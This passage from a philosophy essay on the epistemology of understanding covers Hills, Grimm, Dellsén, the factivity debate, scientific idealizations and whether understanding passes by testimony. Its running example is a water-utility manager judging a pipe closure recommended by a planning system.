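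4. *Conclude that p′ from the information that q′, where these are similar to p and q but not identical.* In the next district, demand is 60 and the pipe that would stay open carries 70. Petra concludes that a closure there would be safe too.
5. *Give the right reason, q, when she has only the information that p.* If a colleague says that tonight's closure is safe and asks why, Petra points to B's spare capacity. She doesn't point to the planning system's good record, which is a reason to believe that the closure is safe but does nothing to keep the taps running.
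6. *Give the right reason, q′, when she has only the information that p′.* If she hears that the next district's closure went off without trouble, she looks for spare capacity there, and finds 10 litres a second of it.

Idris has four of the abilities on this list. He can follow the system's one-line explanation and reword it as "the other pipe is big enough". Because he remembers that B's capacity is why the closure is safe, he can also go from the reason to the conclusion and back by memory alone. He lacks the fourth and sixth abilities. He may not realise that whether the next district's closure is safe depends on how two flows compare, so he may not know what to ask for.

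Hills does not mention refusing, but a manager's most important inference is from a demand of 101 to the conclusion that the closure is *not* safe. That conclusion is hardly similar to p. It still seems fair to count the inference under the fourth ability, because Hills's complaint about the person who condemns eating meat on authority is that he can't draw the relevant distinctions, and some distinctions lead to a different answer. Without such cases, a manager who approved everything could pass for one who understood.

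### Maps, representations and models

Hills says what a person with a grasp can do, but not what in her mind lets her do it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Grimm proposes that what the mind takes in is like a *dependence map*, a kind of diagram that psychologists use to represent causal knowledge. Each point on the map stands for something that can vary, and arrows run from each thing to whatever depends on it. On a map of the water case, arrows would run from the weather to demand, and from demand to the flow through pipe B. Arrows would also run to the taps from both that flow and B's capacity.

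Each point on the map can take different values. Grimm calls such maps "mobile" because changing the value at one point changes the values at the points that depend on it. He argues that a mind that grasps such a map must be mobile too. A person must be able to anticipate how a change at one point would affect the others, as well as agree that the arrows are there.

Suppose a manager has memorised two reversal conditions. The closure becomes unsafe if demand rises by more than 25%, or if pipe B's capacity falls by more than 20%. Each is correct as long as nothing else changes. One night demand is up 12% and sediment has cut the pipe's capacity by 12%. Neither change is near its limit, so he approves the closure. But demand is now 89.6 litres a second, and pipe B can carry only 88. Petra refuses the closure because she can work out the effect of both changes together.

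Wilkenfeld (2013), in *Understanding as representation manipulability*, holds that to understand something is to have a representation of it that one could mentally manipulate in useful ways. Because the manipulation is mental, Petra does not have to be able to turn a valve. A retired fitter who can no longer turn one may understand the network perfectly well, and an apprentice who closes valves in the right order out of habit may not understand it at all. The practical effects of manipulating a representation decide whether it counts, and a diagram, a formula or a rule of thumb might all qualify. The same plan of the district could give a meter reader a good understanding of his round and a manager a poor one of tonight's closure.

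According to Dellsén, a person understands a phenomenon if and only if she grasps a sufficiently accurate and comprehensive model of the dependence relations it stands in. This is an account of objectual understanding, which is understanding of a whole phenomenon, such as the water network. Dellsén uses *model* to mean a structure that somebody has interpreted as representing something. For example, biologists have a pair of equations for how the numbers of predators and prey rise and fall together, but the equations are not a model until somebody says which symbol stands for the predators and which for the prey. Similarly, "80 is less than 100" is just arithmetic until somebody says that 80 is the demand and 100 the capacity of the pipe.

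Such a model also shows where one thing does not depend on another. A manager might learn that pressure in the hilltop streets does not depend on pipe A, because a separate reservoir feeds them. On Dellsén's account, learning this improves her understanding of the network, even though it explains nothing that has happened. He takes this as a reason to deny that understanding a phenomenon always involves having an explanation of it.

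Dellsén says little about grasping. He uses the word for whatever relation holds between a mind and a model, and he allows that the mind may contain the model only as a set of statements describing it. But Carroll's tortoise could accept those statements and draw no conclusion from them. Dellsén explains what a person has to grasp, and we need something like Hills's abilities to explain when she has grasped it.

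Linnemann and Michels (2026), in *Scientific understanding as dependency-grasping*, accept Dellsén's central idea but object that he doesn't ensure that the dependences a person grasps have the right connection to scientific models. They also object that he overlooks the fact that scientific understanding often involves knowing where a model stops being reliable. The second objection also applies outside science. Two managers may use the same model of the district, with a single figure for demand, but only one may know that the figure is an average and unreliable at breakfast time. That manager understands the district better, even though their models are equally accurate and comprehensive.

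### The water and the figures

Petra has never seen the water in pipe B; she looks at two figures on a screen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes John Greco's distinction between the *vehicle* of understanding and its *object*. Greco would say that the figures are the vehicle of Petra's understanding and the flow of water is its object. A good map of Midtown Manhattan is a vehicle for understanding how the streets are laid out. A driver who looks at the fuel gauge and concludes that the tank is half empty has formed a belief about the fuel. She could also think about the gauge itself, such as the length of its needle, but people seldom do.

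Philosophers disagree about whether what a person grasps is out in the world. Jaegwon Kim distinguished two views about what somebody grasps when she understands, say, why a metal bar has rusted. On the view he called *explanatory internalism*, she grasps logical relations among the things she believes. A statement that the bar rusted follows from statements about the damp air, what the bar is made of, and a law connecting them. On *explanatory externalism*, she grasps a relation between the damp and the bar that would hold even if nobody had any beliefs about it.

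Internalists and externalists disagree about the case of the contractor who made up the demand figure. Petra saw correctly that "safe" follows from 80 and 100, and for an internalist that is a large part of understanding. For an externalist, she was trying to grasp how the water would behave, and the figures helped her only insofar as they were connected to the water. An intermediate view, which the encyclopedia finds in the work of Michael Strevens, is that the steps of a good deduction mirror the causal relations they describe, so following the steps lets one grasp the causes. On this view too, a deduction from an invented figure does not mirror the actual causal relations, or does so only by chance.

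Dellsén makes a related point about theories. He could understand the phlogiston theory, a long-discarded account of heat, perfectly and still have only a limited understanding of heat, because the theory is radically false. An approver can be in the same position. She may study the planning system's report until she understands it well enough to reproduce every step and answer any question about it. Whether she also understands what will happen to the water depends on how well the report represents it, and she can't find that out by rereading the report.

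### Are these abilities special?

Because understanding involves abilities, many philosophers have concluded that it is a kind of *know-how*, like knowing how to swim. They argue that no amount of knowledge-that will make a person understand, just as reading a book about swimming does not teach anyone to swim. Some philosophers reply that know-how is itself a kind of knowledge-that, so the argument about understanding seemed to turn into an argument about know-how that was just as hard to settle.

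Sullivan (2018), in *Understanding: not know-how*, thinks that the argument about know-how needn't be settled first, because people use "ability" for different things. A beginner at a potter's wheel may produce a vase by accident. She can truly say that she was able to make one, but she doesn't have the ability to make vases. A trained potter could do it again tomorrow, even with lumpier clay. Knowledge requires the trained potter's kind of reliability, but in forming correct beliefs rather than making things, since a lucky guess isn't knowledge. Sullivan argues that everything on Hills's list is an ability of the knower's kind. According to Morita, Sullivan's example is a detective who knows that his client's wife is having an affair because he can tell trustworthy sources from untrustworthy ones. He uses an ability, but the result is ordinary knowledge of a fact. Sullivan thinks that the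 ability to draw the conclusion in similar cases is just the ability to get things right even if conditions had been slightly different, which any knower must have.

Khalifa comes to the same conclusion from the philosophy of science. He calls his position *deflationary*, meaning that we don't need a substantial theory of understanding on top of a theory of knowing an explanation. In his view, the abilities involved in understanding why something is so are just the reliable abilities involved in knowing a correct explanation of it.

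Mark Newman challenged Khalifa with a case about flight. One person has memorised the statement that aeroplanes can fly because of the difference in air pressure between the top and the bottom of the wing, but she cannot explain how a hang-glider stays up. Another person can work it out. Khalifa replies that the second person knows more. She knows that a difference in air pressure also explains how a hang-glider flies, and she probably has a more detailed description of the link between pressure and flight. Khalifa is happy to agree that the two also differ in ability, because he thinks knowledge involves abilities.

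Morita thinks that Sullivan's argument confuses the abilities people use to acquire knowledge with the abilities they gain by coming to understand something. Suppose Alice reads in a reliable chemistry textbook that ammonia molecules are polar, with a slight negative charge on one side and a slight positive charge on the other, and that this is because each molecule is shaped like a pyramid with a triangular base. She used an ability when she judged that the book was reliable, and she now knows why ammonia is polar. But that ability won't help her say whether ammonia would still be polar if its three hydrogen atoms formed a flat equilateral triangle with the nitrogen in the middle. It would not, because the pulls of the three bonds would cancel out. Bob read the same page and can answer the question. Morita says that Bob understands why ammonia is polar, while Alice only knows why.

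Morita also answers a subtler defence of reductionism from Xingming Hu. Suppose a child says that her toy car is moving because she pushed it, but has no idea what would have happened if she hadn't. Hu says, plausibly, that she does not even know that the push is the cause, so knowing a cause already requires being able to answer some what-if questions. Morita agrees, but says that the child must have this ability before she can know the cause, because it comes with the concept of a cause. For example, I can say that a car crash near the station would have happened even if my cat had not sat on my keyboard, without knowing what caused the crash. Idris can answer easy questions like this. He will say that if pipe B could not carry the load, the closure would not be safe, and he gets this from the word "because".

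The distinction between easy and deeper what-if questions is a good one, but I doubt it shows that understanding involves a new kind of ability. Petra can now say, for any level of demand, whether this closure would be safe, because she could already compare two numbers and has learned that one of them is 100. If the planning system sent Idris both figures and told him to compare them, he could do the same within seconds. In this case, the utility can give Idris Petra's understanding by sending him more facts, as Khalifa would expect.

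Alice's case is harder, since she may have read the whole explanation and still be unable to use it. But Morita concedes that if Alice and Bob started with exactly the same knowledge, Bob must have had some ability before he opened the book that Alice lacked, and leaves open what it was. A reductionist could say it was an ordinary ability to reason about shapes. That would support the claim that understanding requires no special faculty, but not the claim that anyone who knows the reason thereby understands.

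Some of Morita's deeper questions also seem to test for more than understanding. Typhoons in the northern hemisphere turn anticlockwise because the earth rotates. Morita thinks that a student who understands why should be able to say what this implies for water draining from a bathtub in the same hemisphere. It implies very little, because the effect is pronounced only on a very large scale. But a student might have an excellent grasp of how the earth's rotation turns a typhoon and still be wrong about the size of the effect in a bath. Morita admits that the standard is high and that nobody has drawn a clear line between the questions that test for understanding and the ones that go beyond it.

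### How deep must it go?

If it isn't enough for Idris to know that pipe B can carry the load, why is it enough for Petra to know that B can carry 100 litres a second? She doesn't know *why* it can. An engineer would mention the pipe's diameter and the water pressure, and a physicist could explain why those matter. If Petra had to know all of this, she would not understand why the closure is safe until she knew the fundamental physics, and, as Grimm says of the chemist and the onions, hardly anyone would understand anything.

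But "Why is the closure safe?" and "Why can pipe B carry 100?" are different questions. To understand why the closure is safe, Petra needs to grasp how its safety depends on B's capacity, and she does. She can do this without understanding why B has that capacity. A person can understand one explanation in a chain even if the chain never ends.

The earlier links can still matter to the closure. Suppose pipe B carries 100 litres a second when a booster pump is running, but only 60 when it is not. By Woodward's definition, the safety of the closure depends on the pump, because switching it off would leave the district 20 litres a second short. Petra's map doesn't show the pump, so if somebody asks her what would happen in a power cut, she will say that demand might change a little and miss the most important effect, the shortage. The strength of the pipe also depends on the molecular structure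 of the steel, but that won't change in the next 36 hours. Somebody deciding about the closure has reason to trace the chain back to the things that might change, but little reason to go further.

Most events have causes that go back to the beginning of the universe, but Dellsén says that only the few that are salient in a given context add to a person's understanding. This is a reasonable account of how people use the word "understanding", but salience is a risky standard for a manager. If nobody in the control room has ever thought about the pump, it is not salient to them, but it can still fail.

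Understanding can also be deeper when a person knows more about how the reason produces its effect. Petra knows that if demand exceeds what B can carry, the taps will run dry. Her colleague who understands the network knows that pressure will fall first, that the hilltop streets will lose water before the others, and that there may be an hour to reopen pipe A. Khalifa has this sort of detail in mind when he says that the person who can explain the hang-glider knows a fuller description of the link.

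Understanding comes in degrees, whereas knowing that something is true, on most accounts, does not. On Dellsén's account, a person understands something in proportion to how accurate and comprehensive her model of it is. Like Kelp, he thinks that how well she must understand it for people to say simply that she "understands" varies with the conversation. The part of the subject she needs to know about also varies, since understanding human mating means one thing to a physician and another to a psychologist or an ecologist.

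Dellsén points out that making a person's model more complete sometimes makes it less accurate, or the reverse, and that the trade-off can be worthwhile. In *Muddy understanding*, Wilkenfeld (2017) separates two other scales, one for how accurately a person represents the world and one for what she can do as a result. Someone may do well on one scale and badly on the other.

This makes it hard to rank people's understanding. Suppose Petra's colleague thinks, from an out-of-date figure, that pipe B carries 110. On a night when demand is 105, he would approve the closure and the taps would run dry, while Petra would refuse. But if a heatwave is going to push demand to 120 on the second afternoon, Petra would look at tonight's 80 and approve, while he would check the forecast and refuse. Which of them understands the closure better depends on whether the pipe's capacity or the forecast matters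 more to the decision. Dellsén gives no rate for trading accuracy against comprehensiveness, and it is hard to see how any single rate could hold for every use.

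## Whether understanding must be true

Petra's colleague believes that pipe B carries 110 litres a second, but it carries 100. He doesn't know that it carries 110, because a person can know only what is true. Many people would still say that he understands the water network, and perhaps that he understands it better than Petra does. If they are right, a person can understand a subject despite having some false beliefs about it. Philosophers disagree about how much a person can get wrong about a subject and still understand it, and about whether a false belief can ever improve someone's understanding.

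### Reasons and whole subjects

Few philosophers dispute that understanding-why is factive, so that a man who blames an arsonist for an electrical fire doesn't understand why his house burned down. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses one exception, Lynne Rudder Baker, who holds that understanding why something happened means knowing what it is and making reasonable sense of it. Suppose a man who thinks he is psychic sees a stranger trip and believes he caused the fall. His family have always humoured him, so he has some reason to believe in his powers. The fall makes sense to him, but he doesn't understand why it happened. Baker could insist that his explanation isn't *reasonable*, but then she would need to explain what makes an explanation reasonable if its truth doesn't matter.

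Objectual understanding, the understanding of a whole subject, is harder to judge because it involves many beliefs. If all of them had to be true, a historian who had one date wrong would not understand her period. People also say that one person understands a subject better than another because she has fewer false beliefs about it, which implies that the other understands it to some extent.

The opposite extreme is the view that a person can understand a subject without any true beliefs about it. Zagzebski comes close to it. Her example is the belief that objects falling in a vacuum near the earth speed up by 32 feet per second every second. This is not strictly true, because it ignores the gravity of everything except the earth. But the full truth is so complicated that, for most purposes, people understand falling objects better if they believe the simple version.

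The example is good, but it doesn't support such a permissive view. If truth did not matter at all, two people who contradicted each other on every point could understand a subject equally well, and someone with a consistent drug-induced delusion could understand the events he was hallucinating. It would also be odd for a student with a bad grade to say "I thought I understood this, but I don't", since finding out that her beliefs were false would be no reason to take back the claim. A conspiracy theorist can have plenty of what Riggs calls *intelligibility*, which is seeing how ideas fit together, whether or not they match the world.

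### False at the edges

Kvanvig's position lies between these extremes. He holds that a person can understand a subject despite having some false peripheral beliefs about it, but not if any of their central beliefs are false. For example, someone who thinks the Socialist realism movement in Russian art began in 1931 rather than 1932 may still understand modern Russian history.

This view needs a way to tell which beliefs are central, and Kvanvig says little about that. Gordon (2019), in *Elgin on understanding*, proposes that a belief is central if being wrong about it would make a person much less reliable at making predictions and inferences about the subject. In her example, Abel is in prison for a series of murders. He pleaded guilty, and his family believe he did it, but he is innocent. Much of what they think about his character and motives depends on this false belief, so it is central,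 and they don't understand him.

A person's habits can distort the test. If someone used advanced mathematics only to analyse football results, a serious error in some other part of mathematics would never cause her a problem. Gordon therefore suggests judging reliability over a "suitably wide" range of predictions, whether or not the person ever makes them, but doesn't settle how wide the range should be.

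The encyclopedia raises another difficulty for Kvanvig. His view implies that someone with thousands of true beliefs about a large subject doesn't understand it at all if she is wrong about one central point. People don't usually talk that way, and Elgin bases much of her case on ordinary usage.

### Copernicus and the schoolchild

Elgin (2007) argues in *Understanding and The Facts* that requiring understanding to be true is "unduly restrictive" and fits neither ordinary speech nor modern science. One of her examples is a seven-year-old who believes that human beings descended from apes. Strictly speaking, humans and the other great apes descended from a common ancestor that was not an ape. The child's belief is false, and it is central to her view of human evolution. Yet she seems to understand something that a child who thinks humans did not evolve has missed.

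Her other example is Copernicus, who held that the earth travels round the sun in a circle. Kepler showed that the orbit is an ellipse, and later astronomers gave up absolute space, so they describe only how the earth and the sun move relative to each other. Copernicus's theory gave people a better understanding of the planets than Ptolemy's earth-centred theory, and each later theory improved on the one before. Nobody claims that astronomers have reached the final truth. If a false central belief ruled out understanding, then Copernicus did not understand the motion of the planets, and perhaps nobody does today.

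Gordon replies on Kvanvig's behalf that Copernicus understood how the earth and the sun are related, but not the cosmos. No one understands the cosmos now either, since physicists think that about 70% of it is dark energy, which they don't understand. Copernicus was wrong about the sun's absolute position, but Gordon argues that this belief is not central to the narrower subject, because Copernicus could reliably make predictions about the earth and the sun that he had been unable to make before.

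This deals with absolute space but not with the claim that orbits are circular, which is about the very relationship that Gordon says he understood. A defender of Kvanvig could answer that the earth's orbit is nearly circular, since its distance from the sun varies by only about 3% over a year. For many predictions the difference hardly matters. But the same false belief did a lot of harm in the case of Mars, whose orbit is much less circular, and Kepler was working on Mars when he found that circles would not work.

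A factivist might also give Copernicus credit only for what he got right, such as the claim that the earth goes round the sun. *The truth about better understanding?* defends a strictly factive theory against Elgin, covering both false theories and the idealizations that scientists use. Crediting only the truths explains why Copernicus understood more than Ptolemy, but this approach is harder to apply when scientists know an assumption is false and use it anyway.

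### The ideal gas law

An *idealization* is a falsehood that people deliberately keep in a model because it makes the model usable. Unlike Copernicus, who believed in his circular orbits, physicists don't believe their idealizations. Pritchard points out that a scientist can use a false law as a helpful fiction without having any false beliefs. If she took the fiction for fact, her understanding would be flawed. Elgin grants that people need not believe an idealization, and she distinguishes believing something from *accepting* it, which is being willing to use it as a premise. But she thinks that the account through which a person understands something need not consist mainly of truths.

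Her main example is the ideal gas law, PV = NkT, where P is the pressure of the gas, V its volume, N the number of particles, T its temperature, and k a constant. If someone squeezes a gas into half the space at the same temperature, its pressure doubles.

Sullivan and Khalifa (2019), in *Idealizations and Understanding*, give a standard derivation of the ideal gas law. Physicists count the states the gas could be in, giving less weight to those with more energy, and call the total Z. They then assume that the particles do not interact. On that assumption, the position of one particle does not affect where the others can be, so doubling the volume V gives each particle twice as much room, and Z doubles once for each of the N particles. Z is therefore proportional to V^N. The pressure P is kT times the rate at which the logarithm of Z grows with volume. This rate is N/V, so P = NkT/V.

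The ideal gas model falsely assumes that particles don't attract or repel each other. Elgin thinks this assumption still helps people understand real gases, because an idealization can *exemplify* a feature of the thing it represents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains this with her example of a paint sample, which may differ slightly from the shade it is supposed to show but still shows customers what the shade is like. Similarly, an imaginary gas without these forces shows how pressure, volume and temperature are related in real gases.

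Strevens gives a more exact account of when such a falsehood is acceptable. He thinks an explanation should identify the factors that make a difference to what it explains. The forces between particles make no significant difference to how a thin, hot gas behaves when compressed, so physicists can set them to zero. Doing so also highlights that they don't matter. In a passage quoted in *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality*, he writes that the distorted details "do not matter to the explanatory target".

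### Where the benefit comes from

Sullivan and Khalifa think that even this gives the falsehood too much credit. A physicist who drops the false assumption can derive a more accurate equation:

PV/NkT = 1 + B/V + C/V² + D/V³ + …

B covers the forces between pairs of particles, C covers those among groups of three, and so on. In a thin gas V is very large, so every term after the 1 is close to zero, and the ideal gas law follows. The physicist has learned that the forces don't matter in a thin gas without assuming that they don't exist. The idealization saves work, because this calculation is much longer, and it makes an important point stand out. But according to Sullivan and Khalifa, the idealization is right about the forces only because the accurate calculation agrees with it. If the extra terms had been large, the same assumption would have misled people into ignoring them. They conclude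 that the falsehood is merely convenient, and that the understanding comes from the parts of the model that are at least approximately true.

One might object that a falsehood deserves some credit if people would never have noticed the truth without it. Sullivan and Khalifa reply by imagining people who can see that Einstein's IQ is irrelevant to the behaviour of gases only by pretending that gas particles are a community of thinking beings who have banished him. The pretence leads them to a truth, but it doesn't seem to have any value as a source of understanding.

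Their argument also applies to models in social science. Thomas Schelling's model of segregation is a grid with two kinds of resident, who move to the nearest empty space whenever fewer than 30% of their neighbours are of their own kind. The grid ends up segregated, even though no resident wanted that. Everyone in the model is free to move, whereas laws kept people apart in cities such as Baltimore. Researchers have since built more realistic models from surveys of residents' actual preferences, and these models confirm that such preferences can contribute to segregation. If the evidence had shown that racist institutions and prejudice caused all of the segregation in real cities, Schelling's model would have been just as easy to follow, but it would not have identified any actual cause.

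Sullivan and Khalifa use *legibility* for how easy a model is to follow, and they warn against mistaking it for an understanding of what the model is about, since even a crackpot theory can be legible. They accept that a model can't help scientists who find it illegible. They claim only that the existing examples don't show that falsehoods themselves help in this way.

Potochnik, in *Abandoning Veritism*, defends a view closer to Elgin's. She argues that idealizations contribute to understanding because they are false. Understanding is a state of mind, so a good explanation has to fit the world and also be something a person can grasp. An accurate description of everything that affects a phenomenon can hide the pattern that somebody wants to see. For example, game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, shows how cooperation can benefit both bacteria and governments. Biological explanations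 of this kind assume, falsely, that traits spread exactly in proportion to their success. A biologist could replace that assumption with the actual genetics of one species, but would lose the pattern that bacteria share with governments.

Potochnik also points out that scientists keep using the ideal gas law when more accurate equations are available. If its falsehoods were only a drawback, one would expect scientists to switch whenever they could. Sullivan and Khalifa can explain the law's continued use by its convenience, and it is hard to see what observation would decide between the two explanations. Both sides agree that the false assumption makes the pattern easier to see. They disagree about whether making it easier to see is part of giving people understanding or only helps them reach it. Potochnik still says that some accuracy requirement is "undoubtedly necessary".

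Potochnik does disagree with Strevens in a way that matters for the managers. In *Idealization and Many Aims*, she allows scientists to distort even factors that make a difference, provided those factors are unimportant to their immediate interests. The encyclopedia suggests that part of the disagreement may be about what is being explained, since Strevens tends to explain an abstract fact, such as that a gas expanded, while Potochnik tends to explain a concrete event in all its detail.

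*Models Don't Decompose That Way* argues that many of the best scientific models cannot be divided into a true part that accounts for their success and a false part that does no harm. If so, it may be impossible to say which truths in such a model account for its success. The water-pipe example, though, is simple enough to divide.

### The morning peak

Suppose the figure of 80 litres a second is a daily average, and demand rises to 95 every morning. Petra wrongly thinks the district draws a steady 80, compares that with pipe B's capacity of 100, and approves the closure. She is right that the closure is safe, because pipe B has 5 litres a second to spare even at the morning peak.

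Petra also believes the closure would stay safe if demand rose by as much as 25%, from 80 to 100 litres a second. If the peak rises in proportion to the average, the true limit is about 5%, which would take the peak from 95 to 100. During a warm week, demand rises by 10%. Petra calculates 88 and approves the closure. The next morning the district needs 104.5 litres a second, pipe B can't supply it, and some taps run dry.

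| Rise in demand | Petra's figure | Morning peak | Petra's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 95 | Yes | Yes |
| 5% | 84 | 99.75 | Yes | Yes |
| 10% | 88 | 104.5 | Yes | No |
| 25% | 100 | 118.75 | Yes | No |
| 30% | 104 | 123.5 | No | No |

The steady figure does no harm at first, for the same reason that leaving out the forces does no harm in a thin gas. The peak adds 15 litres a second to the average, and Petra thinks she has 20 to spare, so the answer is the same whether or not she counts the peak. After a 10% rise, the peak adds 16.5 but she has only 12 to spare, so counting the peak changes the answer.

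So the steady figure passes Strevens's test for whether tonight's closure is safe, because the peak makes no difference to that. But it fails the test for how far demand could rise before a closure became unsafe, because the peak makes a large difference there. Someone who knew that 80 was an average, and that the peak didn't matter tonight, could use the figure without being misled. Petra thinks demand is 80 at every hour, so she has no reason to suspect that the time of day could ever matter.

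### Did Petra understand?

The natural description is that Petra understands why tonight's closure is safe but is wrong about when it would stop being safe. Elgin can accept this. In a passage that Kelp quotes, she requires an understanding to be grounded in fact, respond to evidence and support nontrivial inferences. Petra's picture comes from real measurements and supports many correct inferences, and she could improve it by learning about the peak, much as Kepler improved on Copernicus. Potochnik can accept it too, if the question is only why the taps will keep running tonight. But a duty manager also has to know when to refuse, and the peak is too important to leave out for that.

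Sullivan and Khalifa can accept the description without giving the steady figure any credit. Petra's picture includes the truth that the district will not need more than pipe B can carry, and this truth explains why the closure is safe. Her limit of 25% depends on the false part of the picture and no longer holds once the peak is included.

For a strict factivist, whether Petra understands depends on exactly what she takes the reason to be. If her reason is that demand will stay within pipe B's capacity, it is true, and she may understand. If it is that demand will never go above 80, it is false, and she never understood why the closure was safe, even on the night when she was right. This seems harsh, because she is much closer to the truth than the man who blames the arsonist. She has identified the right cause and is wrong about how much spare capacity there is.

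Kvanvig's view concerns whole subjects, so it bears on whether Petra understands closures of pipe A in general. By Gordon's test, her belief in a steady demand is central to that subject, because it leads her to the wrong answer for every rise between about 5% and 25%. Kvanvig would then have to say that she has never understood the subject, however many closures she has correctly approved. Kelp thinks that whether we can truly say someone "understands" depends on the tasks that matter in the conversation. Petra may count as understanding if the task is explaining to a resident why the taps will work tonight, but not if it is deciding when to refuse a closure.

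### Simplified briefings

Every briefing leaves something out, and a careful writer will usually check that the recommendation still holds when the missing details go back in. The steady figure of 80 would pass this check, since the closure is safe with or without the peak. But Petra also uses the briefing to work out when she should refuse, and nobody has checked that the simplified figures give the right limit. *A false picture can support the right yes and still mislead about when the yes should become a no.*

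If demand stays within 5% of its usual level for a hundred closures, Petra will approve all of them correctly, and she and the utility will become more confident in her judgement. Her record is evidence that her picture works at ordinary levels of demand, but not that it works when demand rises by 10%.

Sending Petra the demand for every minute of the day would be accurate, but she might not be able to read it in time. It would be better to send a different falsehood, that demand is a steady 95. She would then work out, correctly, that demand can rise by about 5%. But 95 describes the whole day less accurately than 80 does, since it overstates the water the district uses by nearly a fifth. If she had to decide how long a reservoir could supply the district, 80 would be the better figure, because the total would matter more than the peak.

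Potochnik would expect this, because on her view people with different aims need different idealizations of the same thing. Sullivan and Khalifa could reply that 95 works only because demand does reach 95 in the morning. Either way, whoever prepares the briefing needs to know which decisions Petra will use it for. If she will use it to decide when to refuse, they should first work out the limit from the full figures, then choose a simplification that gives the same limit.

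## Whether understanding can be gained by being told

A briefing can present carefully chosen figures, but the approver still has to make sense of them, and other people could read the same briefing and understand much less. Some philosophers conclude from cases like this that nobody can give another person understanding, although people routinely give one another knowledge. If they are right, an expert can inform an approver but can't make her understand what she is approving.

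### From the words to the grasp

Suppose an engineer, Tomas, asks Petra to let him shut the valve on pipe A. "It's safe," he says, "because I'll close it over ten minutes and the surge will be small." A surge is a jump in pressure that happens when moving water stops abruptly, and it can burst a joint. Tomas knows far more about pipes than Petra does.

Petra first has to work out what he is claiming. She thinks about demand all day, and people also talk about surges in demand, so she may take him to mean that the district will want only a little more water than usual. That makes sense to her, but it is not what he said. Plain words can mislead in the same way. Grimm (2019), in *Transmitting Understanding and Know-How*, guesses that readers who learn that he lives in New York will assume he lives in the city, when he lives in a suburb outside it.

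Petra also has to find Tomas credible. If she does, and has interpreted his words correctly, she comes to believe that the closure is safe because the surge will be small. If Tomas knows this, most epistemologists would say that she now knows it too. Like Idris, she has a true reason that she can repeat.

She may still not see what closing a valve slowly has to do with pressure. Suppose she then realizes that a long column of water is moving down the pipe and must push hard against anything that stops it suddenly. Now she can tell that closing the valve over twenty minutes would be safer still and that closing it in five seconds would be much worse, although Tomas mentioned neither. Philosophers disagree about whether Tomas can give her this understanding by telling her, or can only give her information from which she may reach it herself.

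### Why grasping might have to be first-hand

In *Understanding and Testimony*, Hazlett uses the term *testimonial understanding pessimism* for the view that understanding does not pass from speaker to hearer the way knowledge-that does. The view comes partly from Myles Burnyeat. He describes a schoolboy who, like Grimm's student, knows on good authority that certain statements prove a theorem but doesn't see how they are connected. Burnyeat wrote that seeing the connection "is something one can only do for oneself".

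Zagzebski takes the firmest position. In a passage that Boyd (2017) quotes in *Testifying Understanding*, she says that nobody can give someone else understanding except indirectly, when a good teacher recreates the conditions that produce it and hopes the student will acquire it too. Hills reaches a similar view from her claim that understanding involves abilities, since expert advice on how to do something normally helps only people who also practise.

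Grimm uses a corkscrew to illustrate the supposed difference between passing on knowledge and passing on understanding. If he hands you his corkscrew, you have it. If he takes it apart and hands you the pieces, he has hardly given you a corkscrew. Pessimists think a speaker hands over knowledge whole but understanding only in pieces, which some hearers can't put together.

Schools seem to pass on understanding by telling, as in Greco's examples of history lectures and biology courses without a laboratory. Greco thinks every account of understanding has trouble explaining how such teaching passes it on, and that the trouble is worse for people who take understanding to be knowledge of causes. Nearly everyone agrees that telling alone can pass on knowledge, so people who hold this view have to explain why it doesn't pass on understanding just as easily.

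### Traffic

Grimm thinks that people often gain understanding by being told. Someone who asks a friend why he is late, and hears only the word "traffic", understands why the friend is late. Grimm was once waiting for a train at Paddington station when an announcement said that a passenger's illness had delayed it, and he thinks that everyone on the platform then understood why the train was late. In earlier work he had argued that no amount of coaxing can ensure that a hearer sees a connection. He still believes this, but adds that a hearer who is ready to see the connection may do so at once.

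One might object that the passengers understood very little, since they didn't know what the illness was or how it had stopped a train. Grimm replies that a person who passes on a mild case of flu has still passed on flu. The passengers could at least rule out a strike or faulty equipment, and they could later add to what they understood. In *Is knowledge of causes sufficient for understanding?* (2020), Hu argues more generally that anyone who knows what caused something has at least a rudimentary understanding of why it happened. If so, a speaker who passes on knowledge of a cause always passes on a little understanding. But as Morita notes, Hu doesn't claim that such knowledge is enough for a sophisticated understanding.

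A friend who says he was late because of traffic gives the hearer only one fact. She understands why he was late because she already knows how traffic slows a car, and she can work out without help that he would have been on time at five in the morning or on a bicycle. A person who had never seen a road would understand much less from the same explanation.

Boyd distinguishes things that are easy for nearly everybody to understand, such as how to play the video game Pong, in which you move a paddle to hit a square, from things that are easy only for a particular person. In baseball, for example, a pitcher sometimes deliberately lets a strong batter walk to first base. A spectator who knows the game well but has never seen this before may need only to hear that the next batter is weak to understand why. A newcomer given the same explanation still has to work out what the pitcher's team gives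 up by allowing the walk, and what the strong batter might have done instead. Boyd thinks that the prepared spectator has no separate step of grasping left to do, because in making sense of the explanation she fits the new fact into connections she had already grasped.

This also partly answers Hills. An experienced boxer who has only ever fought right-handed opponents may learn how to beat a left-hander from one remark, that she should counter the left instead of the right. The remark gives her a new way to use the boxing ability she already had. Hazlett thinks people can even gain some abilities just by being told. The chef Jacques Pépin teaches people to judge how well a steak is cooked by comparing its feel with that of the muscle at the base of the thumb. When the thumb touches the index finger, the muscle feels like rare meat, and with each further finger it feels like meat that has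 cooked longer. A cook can use this method without practice.

Hazlett also denies that understanding consists of abilities. In his view, people can explain climate change because they understand it, so the ability results from the understanding and is not part of it. He is probably right that this undermines the argument from abilities, since a speaker might pass on the understanding and the hearer might then gain the abilities as a result. This makes less difference to an approver. If the abilities do follow from understanding, a hearer who still can't say what would happen in a slightly different case does not understand.

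### Believing is first-hand too

Tomas can't see the connection for Petra. Hazlett replies that Tomas can't believe anything for her either, and nobody concludes from this that he can't give her knowledge. Hearers always have some work to do. Someone who has never met the terms "phoneme" and "allophone" won't learn from a linguist, however reliable, that phonemes can take variant allophones. Aristotle opens the *Posterior Analytics* by observing that teaching by reasoning always starts from something the pupil already knows.

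I think Hazlett and Grimm are right that being first-hand doesn't set understanding apart. The two kinds of failure do differ, though, in how easily a hearer notices them. Someone who doesn't know what an allophone is will probably realize it and ask. But a hearer who misses a connection may not think to ask, because she has a true sentence that she can repeat and act on. Petra's mistake about the surge is worse than either, because the wrong meaning fits what she knows so well that nothing seems to be missing. Hazlett shares this worry and says that people increasingly overestimate their ability to understand what experts tell them.

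### Deferring and cooperating

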